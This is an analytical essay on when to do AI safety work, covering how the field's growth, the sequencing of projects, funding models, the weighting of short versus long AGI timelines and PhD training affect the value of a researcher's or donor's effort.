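Suppose a field makes 10 discoveries a month now and would make 100 a month after AGI, and a group of researchers puts the field one month ahead. After AGI, AI could make those 10 discoveries in three days, so each later discovery comes only three days sooner. But ten times as many discoveries come sooner, so on any given day people still have 10 more than they would have without the group. If all discoveries were equally useful, the group's lead would be worth as much each year after AGI as before it. In practice, its value would probably fade as the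 most useful discoveries ran out. Research aimed at one specific result, like the cheaper drug, loses much more of its value.

Later AI is less able to replace work that saves lives now. If a child would die of malaria in 2027, an invention in 2033 would come too late to save her. The same commenter compared this with computer scientists, who write fast programs even though they could wait for faster computers. AGI still affects how long the child lives. Suppose she would normally live another 60 years, but there is a 20% chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone after seven. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 7 = 49.4 years, so the treatment keeps about 82% of its value. It could be worth more than usual if AI extended her life.

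A charity that plans to open a vaccine factory in 2035 can't rely on this argument, because AI might supply a better vaccine by then. The argument is about when the benefit arrives, so it also applies to causes other than health. Another commenter on *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* offered Jurkovic a $10,000 bet against superintelligence arriving by the end of 2029, hoping to win money for animal welfare. The commenter didn't expect animal welfare donations to become much less cost-effective over the next few years.

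The value of starting a long policy project before AGI depends on how much of the work AI could later speed up. Suppose an official starts work on a new AI regulator in 2027, AGI arrives in 2031, and the regulator opens in 2033. If nobody had started before AGI, AI could draft the law in a day, but legislators would still have to pass it and somebody would have to set up the office. If that took four years, the regulator would open in 2035, two years later than it did with the official's early start. Those two years could be very valuable if governments were making important decisions about AI at the time, but they could be worth nothing if the official had designed the regulator for a kind of AI that nobody used any more.

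Coalitions may stay useful for longer than detailed rules. *Which questions can't we punt?* suggests that support for an idea, once built, could last well into the transition, and warns against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI's advice. A law student could therefore spend 2027 getting legislators to care about who controls automated armies, and leave the exact wording of a treaty until later.

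Jurkovic now thinks that even a few years may be too long for policy work. His median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. In many scenarios where the leading company fails to make its AI safe, he thinks avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months. He therefore favours pressing AI companies directly and lobbying in California. On his forecast, a regulator that opens in 2033 would be too late to affect the most important decision. But a successful pause would also delay competing results from AI, which would give slower projects more time to be useful.

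E accounts for nearly all the value of safeguards that must exist when AGI arrives. Jurkovic's original post lists several that he thought were missing, including security good enough to stop governments stealing the most advanced AI, and a plan for safely handing AI research over to AI systems. He also wanted companies to commit computing power to safety in advance, because safety work could be much more likely to succeed with 25% of the total than with 0.1%. A safeguard finished a month after the handover might be useless, whereas a drug that arrives a month late loses only a month of benefit.

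A safeguard finished on time helps only if someone adopts it. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* advises researchers outside the AI companies to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that a company will use it. A method worth 1,000 units with a 2% chance of adoption is worth 20, less than the chemist's 30. Some safeguards also need equipment or long preparation. A commenter on the post about punting pointed out that strategy is almost pure thinking, whereas monitoring for new diseases and defending against them may involve unavoidable delays. AI could design a good monitoring network in 2032, but if the sensors took two years to install, the network wouldn't detect an outbreak in 2033.

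Some safeguards don't have to be ready on the day AGI arrives. The commenter who questioned Jurkovic's claim thought that several AGIs and their developers might still be racing to build better successors afterwards. A safe AGI would then need a way to make its successor safe too. Suppose it could find one in a year, but a rival could build the next generation in six months. If people had worked out the method before AGI, it would be ready in time, even though the AGI could have found it itself.

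## Why one year of work before AGI can be worth more than another

Lawsen gave every year of work before AGI the same value. In the formula for a career's value, a(t) therefore changes only if the person herself becomes more productive. But the same work by the same person could do much more good in 2026 than in 2031, or much less, because the field around her changes. She would have fewer colleagues in 2026, but by 2031 she would know more about the AI that people were trying to make safe.

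### Ord's five effects

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) describes five effects of timing. One favours working later, and the other four favour working sooner.

Ord's reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more urgent, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. By waiting, they could have chosen better. Ord has since pointed out that there were no large language models nine years ago, so nobody could have tested a safety method on one.

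*Course setting* means noticing that a field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. Such a mistake wastes more work the longer it lasts.

*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in what a person or an organisation can do. Like career capital, it is worth more the earlier it comes. A charity, for example, benefits most from fixing its management early, especially if bad management could destroy it.

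*Growth* uses labour to get more labour later. Somebody can earn money, invest it at a few percent a year, and after two or three decades hire twice as many people as they could have at the start. Recruiting can multiply labour much more, since recruits bring in others. Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could easily produce a hundred hours of later work. He had co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and it now has over 10,000 members. But growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

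*Serial depth* is the number of stages that must be done one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, so a project with many stages has to start early. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others.

In a 2014 survey, the median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040 among experts and 2050 among the leading researchers. Ord therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He thought specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, whereas work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. He recommended concentrating on growth and course setting for about a decade and leaving most technical research for later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect or give donors something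 to support.

### When only a few years remain

Both of Ord's factors of ten depend on a long wait. If each builds up steadily over 30 years, it grows by about 8% a year. The next table shows the factors over shorter periods at that rate, with specific research done just before the deadline counting as 1.

| Years until the deadline | Specific research done now | Work on growth done now |
|---|---|---|
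| 30 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.2 |

With 30 years left before AGI, work on growth is 100 times as valuable as specific research. With five years left, it is only about twice as valuable, and even this overstates its value, because new people need time to become useful. Suppose a year of recruiting brings in two people who wouldn't otherwise have joined, and each needs two years of training. With 30 years left, they do 54 years of work between them before AGI. With five years left they do four, and with three years left they do none, so the recruiter would have contributed more by doing the research herself.

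Course setting holds its value better, because the field it can redirect is now much larger. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. If a tenth of them are working on something useless, anyone who persuades them to change a year sooner saves 110 years of work, even if AGI is only two years away.

Ord has shifted his advice in the direction the table suggests and now gives direct work on AI a bonus for being early. But some slow projects have succeeded. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. On Ord's median of 2038, a new field that took ten years to build would have slightly better than even odds of being ready in time, but on Kokotajlo's median of December 2030, it would probably be too late.

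### How growth raises the value of early work

Todd estimated the growth effect in his reply to Lawsen's post. He guessed that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10% to 20% or more when the danger arrived. A year of community-building would then be 10% to 20% more valuable if done one year earlier. He concluded that a year of work now would be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work ten years later, other things being equal.

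A field that grows 10% a year is 2.6 times as large after ten years (1.1^10), and one that grows 20% a year is 6.2 times as large. Growing tenfold in that time takes about 26% a year. Todd's range is a little high for growth of 10% to 20%, but he expected faster growth at first. If growth starts at 40% and falls steadily to 10% in the tenth year, the field grows about ninefold.

Compounding at these rates assumes that people already in the field cause its growth, but news about AI also draws people in without any recruiting. If news accounts for half of a 20% growth rate, the effect of an extra recruit compounds at only 10% a year, and after ten years the field has 2.6 more people instead of 6.2.

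The reason for any slowdown matters too. Suppose a field of 1,000 people grows by 40% this year, and in ten years it has 9,000 people and grows by 10%. If growth has slowed because the field is running out of interested people, recruiting 400 extra people now only puts it one year ahead of schedule. Ten years later, a one-year lead is worth 900 people, so each early recruit has become 2.25 people, rather than the 9 they would have become if their number had grown in proportion to the field.

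Todd thought that effects like these could be very large, especially as timelines get short. For the field's growth, that seems right only if short timelines also make the field grow faster. A field growing 20% a year becomes only 2.1 times as large in four years, so there is less to gain from being early when AGI is close.

The available figures suggest that Todd's guess about current growth was reasonable. AI safety organisations grew from roughly 400 full-time staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. Technical staff rose from about 300 to 600, and staff in policy, advocacy and similar work rose from about 100 to 500. Some of this increase probably comes from a more thorough count. A curve fitted to the technical staff numbers since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. The totals are far below the ceiling of 10,000 that 80,000 Hours gives, partly because they leave out people who work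 on safety at universities or companies without belonging to a safety organisation.

Funding has been much less steady. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) estimated that money committed to effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of the field's funding, had grown by 21% a year since 2015. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of the estimate. Without his fortune, the growth rate would have been about 6%.

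*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) points out that many Anthropic employees want to give effectively and could have billions to donate once the company sells shares to the public. In December 2025, a prediction market put the median date for this at June 2027, and the author was considering using savings to give before then. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) also urges people to give before that money arrives. It argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, partly because candidates are deciding what to say about AI during the 2026 elections.

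A donor loses influence when richer donors arrive, but a worker might gain it, because the new donors need people who can run projects and judge proposals. If funding grows faster than the number of experienced staff, a year of skilled work in 2028 could be worth more than one in 2026.

It is less clear that growth makes early research more valuable. If each year has a limited number of good projects, supervisors or computers, each researcher adds less when the field is crowded, so it is better to work before it grows. But if extra researchers add less only because the field solves its easiest problems first, the timing may not matter. Suppose a researcher solves an easy problem in 2026. Whoever would have solved it in 2027 moves on to a harder one, and later researchers do the same. By the time AGI arrives, the field has solved one more hard problem, as it would have if the first researcher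 had worked in 2031 instead.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Todd also argued that 100 people working for one year won't achieve anywhere near as much as ten people working for ten years, although both do 100 years of work. A simple formula shows why:

**Time needed = s + p/n**

Here s is the number of years needed for steps that must happen in sequence, p is the number of person-years of work that people can divide among themselves, and n is the number of people. Suppose s is 3 and p is 60. Ten people need nine years and 100 people need 3.6, but no team can finish in less than three. If AGI is five years away, a team of 30 that starts now finishes just in time. If everyone waits more than two years, the project will be late however many people join it.

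Starting early can therefore decide whether such a project succeeds. But if s is 8 and AGI is five years away, starting now is already too late, unless AI speeds up the steps or a half-finished result is useful.

Nobody knows how large s is for AI safety. The examples Ord found in business writing suggested a couple of years at most. If that is typical, a planner who expects AGI in ten years has time to wait, but one who expects it in three doesn't. Some problems probably take longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, and warns that putting off slow work like this sometimes has a downside.

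### Models of when to spend

Several people have modelled how fast a donor should spend money on AI safety, which is similar to asking when a field should use its labour. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a donor decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. In the model, everybody dies if total research spending is too low when AGI arrives. The donor does best by spending up to 3% of the money a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, but 5% a year in the first decade if the median is only ten years away.

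These rates are low partly because money left over after AGI has value in the model. In an earlier draft, leftover money was worth nothing, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, in some cases everything. A donor who assumes that money is worthless after AGI has much more reason to hurry, as does a worker who sets w to 0.

When a commenter asked about labour, the author tried a version in which the field has 1% of the people it needs and can grow by 20% a year through recruiting. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to do no research until then. The field would take 25 years to grow a hundredfold, so any earlier research would probably have been too little. But under this plan, no research would be ready in the half of cases where AGI arrives before 2050. The author wasn't sure this version was right, and it treats safety as all or nothing. If some research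 is better than none, the field should start sooner.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of a good outcome rises gradually with research and with influence over the people who develop AI. They found that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending schedule did 39% better than a constant 4% a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, and 12% better if it was 2050.

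Their model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted he spent only five minutes on some of his estimates. When he replaced nearly all the inputs with ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6%. This still supports spending faster than funders did in 2022, but it is far below 35%.

Cook's inputs also allow a rough estimate for Todd's comparison. Cook assumed that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. If spending is proportional to the number of people, ten people working for ten years produce about five times as much as 100 people working for one, because each person produces less when more people work in the same year. The model also assumes that money turns into research immediately. This leaves out steps that take a fixed time, so the model may understate the advantage of starting early.

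In a second model, Cook and Corlouer divided effort between building capacity, such as skills and trust, and direct work, which loses half its usefulness in under a year and a half. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan at first put no more than about 3% of capacity a year into direct work. With a median of 2030, it put in 5% to 10%. Direct work peaked after the most likely year for AGI, because capacity was growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum found this so counterintuitive that they thought it might count against the model. Cook and Corlouer noted that they had assumed almost no chance of AGI in the next few years, and that a higher chance would mean more direct work at the start.

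Uncertainty about the date alone is enough to favour early spending. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* gives a simple example with two possible deadlines, five years and ten years away. A donor can spend half her money evenly over the first five years and the other half evenly over all ten. She gives away 15% of the original total in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the last five.

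### Which work gains most from being early

Lawsen replied to Todd that people working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like, and Todd agreed that he should have mentioned this. Lawsen also pointed out that someone who does a PhD mostly loses the junior years of her career, when she would have produced least, so any extra value placed on early work applies to less work than it first seems.

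The next table compares work done in 2026 with the same work done in 2031, assuming AGI arrives some years after that. It uses 20% growth, Cook's estimates for crowding and influence, and, for research only, an 8% yearly loss from nearsightedness.

| Kind of work | Value in 2026 if the same work in 2031 counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| Recruiting, if people in the field cause all its growth | 2.5 |
| Recruiting, if they cause half its growth | 1.6 |
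| Research, if crowded years are less productive | 1.3 |
| Gaining influence over AI companies | 0.9 |
| Research, if early solutions only move others on to harder problems | 0.7 |

Influence scores poorly because Cook expects half of it to disappear in under three years, as staff leave or other companies take the lead. Influence is easier to gain early, when fewer people are competing for it, and this makes up for most of the loss. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't apply to someone who can affect a law that a parliament will vote on this year. If the law is likely to last, she should act now, because the same effort in 2031 might achieve nothing.

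Supervising junior researchers may become more valuable with time. Lawsen argued that most of the field's growth had come from junior people who need direction. In 2026, some 2,000 to 2,500 people will probably finish research fellowships in AI safety, about twice as many as the field's organisations employed in 2025. If a junior researcher produces 0.3 units of good a year alone and 0.6 with an experienced supervisor, a supervisor with two juniors adds 0.6 units a year, and one with five adds 1.5.

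Future AI systems could similarly raise the value of experience. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two possibilities. If AI only adds its own research to what people produce, a person's expertise is worth no more than before. If AI multiplies what an expert can do, expertise she builds today could be worth ten times as much when AI does most of the research, because she would know which questions to give it and could spot its mistakes. In that case, a year of safety research in 2026 might be valuable mainly for what the researcher learned, even if her results were out of date by 2031.

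## Whether to plan for short timelines beyond their probability

Some people argue that a career planner should act as though AGI will arrive sooner than she expects. She can do this without changing her forecast. If her work would do far more good in a world where AGI is close, she has reason to give that world more attention than its probability alone would justify.

Cotton-Barratt made an early version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He reasoned that nobody knows when a risk will arrive, that each extra person working on it adds less than the one before, and that more people will work on it in future. Those future workers can help if AI comes late, but only people already working on the risk can help if it comes soon. He concluded that the field might be putting too little effort into preparing for an early arrival, even though he thought one relatively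 unlikely.

### Probability times leverage

*Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. The rule is to give each timeline a weight:

**Weight = probability × leverage**

In his 2023 reply to Lawsen, Todd imagined someone who gives a one-third chance to AGI within ten years, one-third to a medium timeline and one-third to a longer one. He suggested people might do best to split their effort roughly 70%, 15% and 15% across the three. Some would still build career capital for the long term, but fewer than usual.

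Todd didn't say how much leverage he had in mind. If effort should be proportional to the weights, then because the three timelines are equally likely, effort aimed at the short one must do 70/15, or about 4.7 times, as much good as effort aimed at either of the others. The weighting makes a big difference to slow projects. Suppose a project pays off once, in ten years, and is worthless if AGI comes first. On the planner's actual forecast, it keeps two-thirds of its value, so it has to be 1.5 times as good to match a payoff today. On the weighted forecast, it keeps only 30%, so it has to be 3.3 times as good.

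But the best split is proportional to the weights only if each doubling of the effort on a timeline adds the same amount of good. Other assumptions imply different amounts of leverage:

| How the good done on a timeline grows with effort | Best split | Leverage that would justify 70/15/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the effort does twice the good | Everything on the timeline with the highest weight | None |
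| Four times the effort does twice the good | Proportional to the square of the weight | 2.2 |
| Each doubling of effort adds the same amount | Proportional to the weight | 4.7 |
| Each doubling of effort halves the remaining problem | Proportional to the square root of the weight | 22 |

Someone confident that the leverage is 4.7 could therefore still be wrong about how to split effort between timelines. If quadrupling the effort doubles the good it does, 92% of the field's effort should go to the short timeline.

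All of this assumes that effort aimed at one timeline is useless if a different one turns out to be right. A commenter on Ord's essay expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI comes later, but work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AGI comes soon. For example, a safety test that a company adopts in 2027 may still catch problems in 2035, but a student who plans to enter government in 2035 can't do much there in 2028. If the commenter is right, short timelines deserve more effort than their weight suggests.

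In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists several factors that could raise or lower leverage. Fewer people will have worked on AI safety if AGI comes soon, though a planner who already values early work more because the field is growing shouldn't count this twice. It is also easier to predict how companies will build AGI if they do it in the next few years. On the other hand, many people in the field are still junior and would have more influence in ten years. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may also expect to achieve more under a later government.

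The overall risk of catastrophe can strengthen or weaken the case for focusing on short timelines. Delaney points out that if a catastrophe is unlikely, most of the risk probably comes from unusually short timelines, so someone who wants to prevent one should concentrate on those. If a catastrophe is very likely, people may survive mostly in worlds where AGI comes late, and extra effort might do more good there.

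A simple model gives both results. Suppose a piece of work improves the odds of survival by a tenth, whatever they were before. If the chance of survival was 50%, it rises by 2.4 percentage points. If it was 90%, it rises by 0.8 points, and if it was 1%, by only 0.1. The work therefore adds most when the chance of survival is near 50%. A person should concentrate on short timelines if they think those are risky and long ones fairly safe, but not if they think short ones are nearly hopeless.

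Delaney finds the reasons for favouring short timelines slightly stronger overall, and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of a forecast instead of the median. This means planning for about 2033 instead of 2038 on Ord's forecast, and for early 2029 instead of December 2030 on Kokotajlo's. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic, since people should consider what their work would do on every timeline. Like planning for the median, it also replaces a wide spread of dates with one.

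### What the work is meant to change

In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill challenge the view that short timelines obviously have more leverage. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They set aside how likely each one is.

If advanced AI arrives by 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to develop it first, in a world much like the present one. Few governments or industries outside software would have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreement would cover the most powerful systems. AI would then improve very quickly. People who work on AI safety would have plenty of money from investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well.

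By 2035, China might be ahead, especially if it could make its own advanced chips, and other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders. Society would have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to improve more slowly after automation in this case, so people might be able to use many human-level AI workers to help prepare for superintelligence.

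They then separate two ways of improving the long-term future:

**Takeover impact = reduction in the risk of an AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover**

**Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover**

Research that makes AI systems easier to control has mostly takeover impact, while work that makes it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help has mostly trajectory impact. Many projects have both, but Taylor and MacAskill treat the two kinds of impact separately to keep the comparison simple.

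The usual argument for planning for short timelines is based only on how much a person can reduce the risk of AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill add that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. They estimate that this future is worth 30% to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 timeline, and 55% to 90% more than on the 2045 timeline. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good.

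She also has to allow for probability. If she gives the 2027 timeline a 15% chance and the 2035 timeline 30%, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk by 2.6 to 3 times as much as work aimed at 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would probably have enough extra influence under the 2027 timeline to make up for the future being less valuable in that case. There would be no time to train many others, so the field would be short of skilled people. This conclusion is only about influence, so someone who thinks 2027 very unlikely could accept it and still plan for a later date.

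For funders, they favour planning for timelines closer to 2035. New projects take time to build, and it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. A slower transition might also give funders time to pay for AI researchers on a large scale. In Cook and Corlouer's model of spending on AI safety, a funder may learn the arrival date from a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI, and then tries to spend all its remaining money. This last-minute spending would be much less useful if everyone worth hiring already had a job.

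For trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour long timelines such as 2045, because they think people are more likely to avoid a takeover if they have longer to prepare. But they take seriously the objection that current AI systems may be easier to give human values because they learn from human writing before any other training, and that a later kind of AI might lack this advantage.

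They don't know whether a given effort would improve the future more on long or short timelines. People would understand the problems better by 2045. But many people who currently work on AI safety work for or collaborate with the leading AI companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese company.

The chance of avoiding a takeover matters more when the risk of one is higher. If the risk is 40% on short timelines and 10% on long ones, the same improvement to the future is worth 1.5 times as much on long timelines (0.9/0.6). If the risks are 4% and 1%, the improvement is worth only 3% more. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely on any timeline therefore has little reason to follow the advice about 2045, unless she also expects to achieve more by then.

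These conclusions conflict with Todd's less than they seem to. Both 2027 and 2035 are less than ten years away, and Forethought recommends that people trying to prevent a takeover concentrate on timelines of two to ten years. The main disagreement is about whether the earlier part of that period deserves special attention. However, the estimates of the future's value don't justify a leverage of 4.7. To have 4.7 times the leverage of work aimed at 2045, work aimed at 2035 would also have to reduce the risk by two and a half to three times as much.

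### Where the estimates come from

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of an almost ideal outcome. They name several things that could prevent such an outcome, and they each guess the chance of avoiding these on each timeline. Every figure in the table is conditional on people having avoided a takeover and the problems in the rows above.

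| Chance over about the next century | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
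| They think their values through well and can bargain with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| **Relative value of the future, as published** | **0.21, 0.27, 0.14** | **0.044, 0.068, 0.043** |

In her first row, the 2027 timeline, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining enough of a lead to overpower every rival, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and about a 50% chance that power then becomes extremely concentrated. Together these make a 24% risk. For 2045, she lowers the chance of a coup in a dominant United States to 7% but raises China's chance of dominance to 50%.

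The other rows are much less well supported. Taylor and MacAskill describe many of the figures as guesses they can't explain, and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last set of probabilities. Yet these rows produce most of the difference between 2027 and 2035. In relative terms, Taylor rates the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power only about 5% higher in 2035 than in 2027, but the chance that people with good enough values have power 14% higher. MacAskill's figures show the same pattern.

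There also seems to be an arithmetic slip. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14, and rounding can't explain the difference. With 0.157, the future would be worth about 75% more on her 2035 timeline than on her 2045 one, instead of the 93% in the appendix.

The range of 30% to 50% reflects only the disagreement between two colleagues with similar assumptions, so the real uncertainty is much wider. They had expected the future to look best on long timelines, and changed their minds partly because the exercise made them think harder about China. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked short timelines first. Forethought's advice to consider the value of the future as well as the risk of a takeover doesn't depend on the numbers, but a factor of 1.3 isn't a good reason for a planner to change jobs.

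### Whether the field already favours short timelines

Ord agrees that society should prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would warrant, because people will be least ready then. He thinks governments do far too little of this. But in *Broad Timelines*, Ord claims that people who already work on AI are hedging heavily towards early arrival, and may even have started betting on it. He thinks they probably underrate work that needs five years or more to produce results.

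This could be true even if Todd is right about leverage. If the field has 1,100 people, a 70/15/15 split would put 770 on short timelines and 165 each on medium and long ones. But if 900 already work on short timelines and 100 on each of the others, the next person would do nearly twice as much good working on medium or long timelines as on short ones, assuming each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. Ord and Todd could therefore agree about the ideal split and still give her different advice.

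Nobody seems to have counted how many people work on each timeline. Ord sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones, but a field can talk constantly about short timelines while much of its work still depends on long ones. Ord admits that the full range of work is hard to know, and Delaney suggests measuring it. One commenter on Ord's essay thinks the field is hedging badly because too few people are trying to slow AI down. The commenter had also seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than keeping AI under control if AGI came soon.

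Long timelines also need different work. Ord thinks AI technology and world politics could change a great deal in the nine years to 2035. By then, American export controls might have encouraged China to build a strong chip industry, unemployment might have reached double digits and made strict regulation of AI popular, and people who had warned of imminent danger might have lost their credibility. He therefore advises people to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs today's companies and governments, and more open to plans that couldn't work at present. In his interview with Wiblin, he gives the example of a European or international alternative to an American AI project, which would be pointless if AGI were two years away but might be the most important thing to work on if it were ten years away.

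A reader of Delaney's post suggested doing work for short timelines now and work for long timelines later, if there is still time. Delaney thinks it is easier to switch from planning for short timelines to planning for long ones than the reverse, since someone who learns that AGI is further away has time to make a new plan. Postponing work makes sense if people can do it quickly, but projects whose steps have to happen in sequence, such as building a new research field, can't wait.

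### One person and the whole field

A 70/15/15 split describes a whole field and is little help in deciding how any one person should spend her week. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and compare an employee of a leading AI company with a student. The employee would do 20 units of good by preparing for an early arrival if AGI came early, or 12 by preparing for a late one if it came late. For the student, the figures are 2 and 8. If the employee prepares only for an early arrival and the student only for a late one, their expected total is 10 + 4 = 14 units. If each divides their time equally between the two, the total falls to 10.5. In practice it could fall further, because half a medical degree or half a treaty may be worth very little.

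Delaney makes the same point about people with identical forecasts, arguing that those in AI companies and important government posts should focus more on very short timelines, while those still at school should focus on longer ones. Todd also gives different advice to people at different career stages.

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. The mayor has to make sure somebody is working on each, but an engineer who is good at earthworks can spend all her time on them. If the volcano erupts early, she may feel foolish for spending a year on a half-finished wall. Ord thinks this feeling is a poor guide to whether she chose well, since she couldn't have known the date.

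No one is in charge of deciding who does what in AI safety. In the comments on Lawsen's 2023 post, Cook wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should do PhDs, taking into account how well a PhD suits each of them. Lawsen suspected they disagreed somewhat about how much this number had changed, but he thought a more important disagreement was whether to allocate talent by first deciding what fraction of people should do what. He thought this was usually a bad method, although he admitted he hadn't argued for this. Cook worried that the post would push a few more people towards PhDs, but he called this guess highly speculative.

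Lawsen has a good case against telling people where to work, because a central planner would know very little about each person's abilities or prospective supervisor. But people who advise thousands of readers affect the split whether they mean to or not. If they all tell readers to prepare for short timelines, too many may do so, including students who could have done much more good later. Cook proposes a higher bar for personal fit, which avoids assigning anyone to a job, but to set the bar an adviser still needs a rough idea of how many people are already doing PhDs and how many would be enough.

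## Starting now or training first: a worked comparison

A graduate with a PhD place and a job offer has a smaller problem than advisers, who have to think about how many people should do PhDs. She needs to know how much the training would raise her later output, and whether that makes up for the work she would miss in the meantime and the chance that AGI arrives before she finishes.

### What a PhD contains

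Lawsen's figure of 45% for a six-year delay (41/91) assumes that a PhD student contributes nothing for six years, but PhD students do research, and the years they give up are the most junior ones of a career. Some careers also require a PhD, or nearly do, so someone who skips it takes a different job rather than reaching the same one six years sooner. She will probably spend the first year or two of that job learning the basics, and it could be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

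Professors need a PhD, and in AI governance it can make a person more credible, but employers in machine learning mostly want evidence of good work. According to *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study what happens inside AI models, have no graduate degrees. The post, written by someone who left a German PhD, still describes a PhD as a good place to learn which research ideas are worth pursuing, because students are free to try their own and see them fail.

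The post also points out that a student who cares about AI safety may take a university place from somebody who doesn't, whereas an AI safety organisation would otherwise have hired another person with the same aims. If the organisation's second choice would have done 80% as well, the graduate adds only a fifth of her output by accepting the job. Her total output therefore overstates the value of starting now.

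The amount of research students do varies a lot by subject. Larivière (2011), in *On the shoulders of students?*, matched all 27,393 people enrolled in PhDs in Quebec between 2000 and 2007 with the papers they published. In the health sciences, 63% published at least one paper during the PhD, compared with 40% in the natural sciences and engineering, about 10% in the social sciences and 4% in the arts and humanities. Students helped write about a third of the province's papers, but nearly all of their science papers had other authors, so their share of the work was smaller.

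The database covered journals much better than conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so it probably undercounted students in that field. "Six empty years" is far too pessimistic for a PhD in machine learning, but it may be closer to the truth for one in political science, unless the thesis itself is useful.

A student who stops halfway may keep much less than half of the benefit. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate that the final year of college raises earnings by roughly 30%, while each of the first three raises them by only about 6%. On those figures, someone who leaves after three years gets about a third of the gain. Employers pay for the finished degree as well as for what the student learned. If the same is true of a policy PhD, a student would lose most of its value if AGI arrived in the fifth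 year. A machine learning student who leaves in her fifth year with three good papers loses less.

### How experience changes output

The guide estimates that people's output rises two- to fivefold as they advance in a career. Output peaks at around 30 in pure mathematics and theoretical physics, 40 in psychology and chemistry, and 50 in history, philosophy and medicine. The average first-term US president is 55. A future politician therefore loses more to short timelines than a future mathematician of the same age.

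*The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) studied 6,388 professors in Quebec. The number of papers a professor published each year rose sharply between the ages of 28 and 40, then more slowly until about 50. The average impact of a paper fell until the age of 50. But among professors who were still publishing, the number of highly cited papers a year kept rising with age until at least 70. Before 50 they were publishing more papers overall, and after 50 a larger share of their papers were highly cited. As they aged, their names also moved towards the end of the author list, where the leader of a team usually appears. Much of what experience adds seems to come from directing other people's work.

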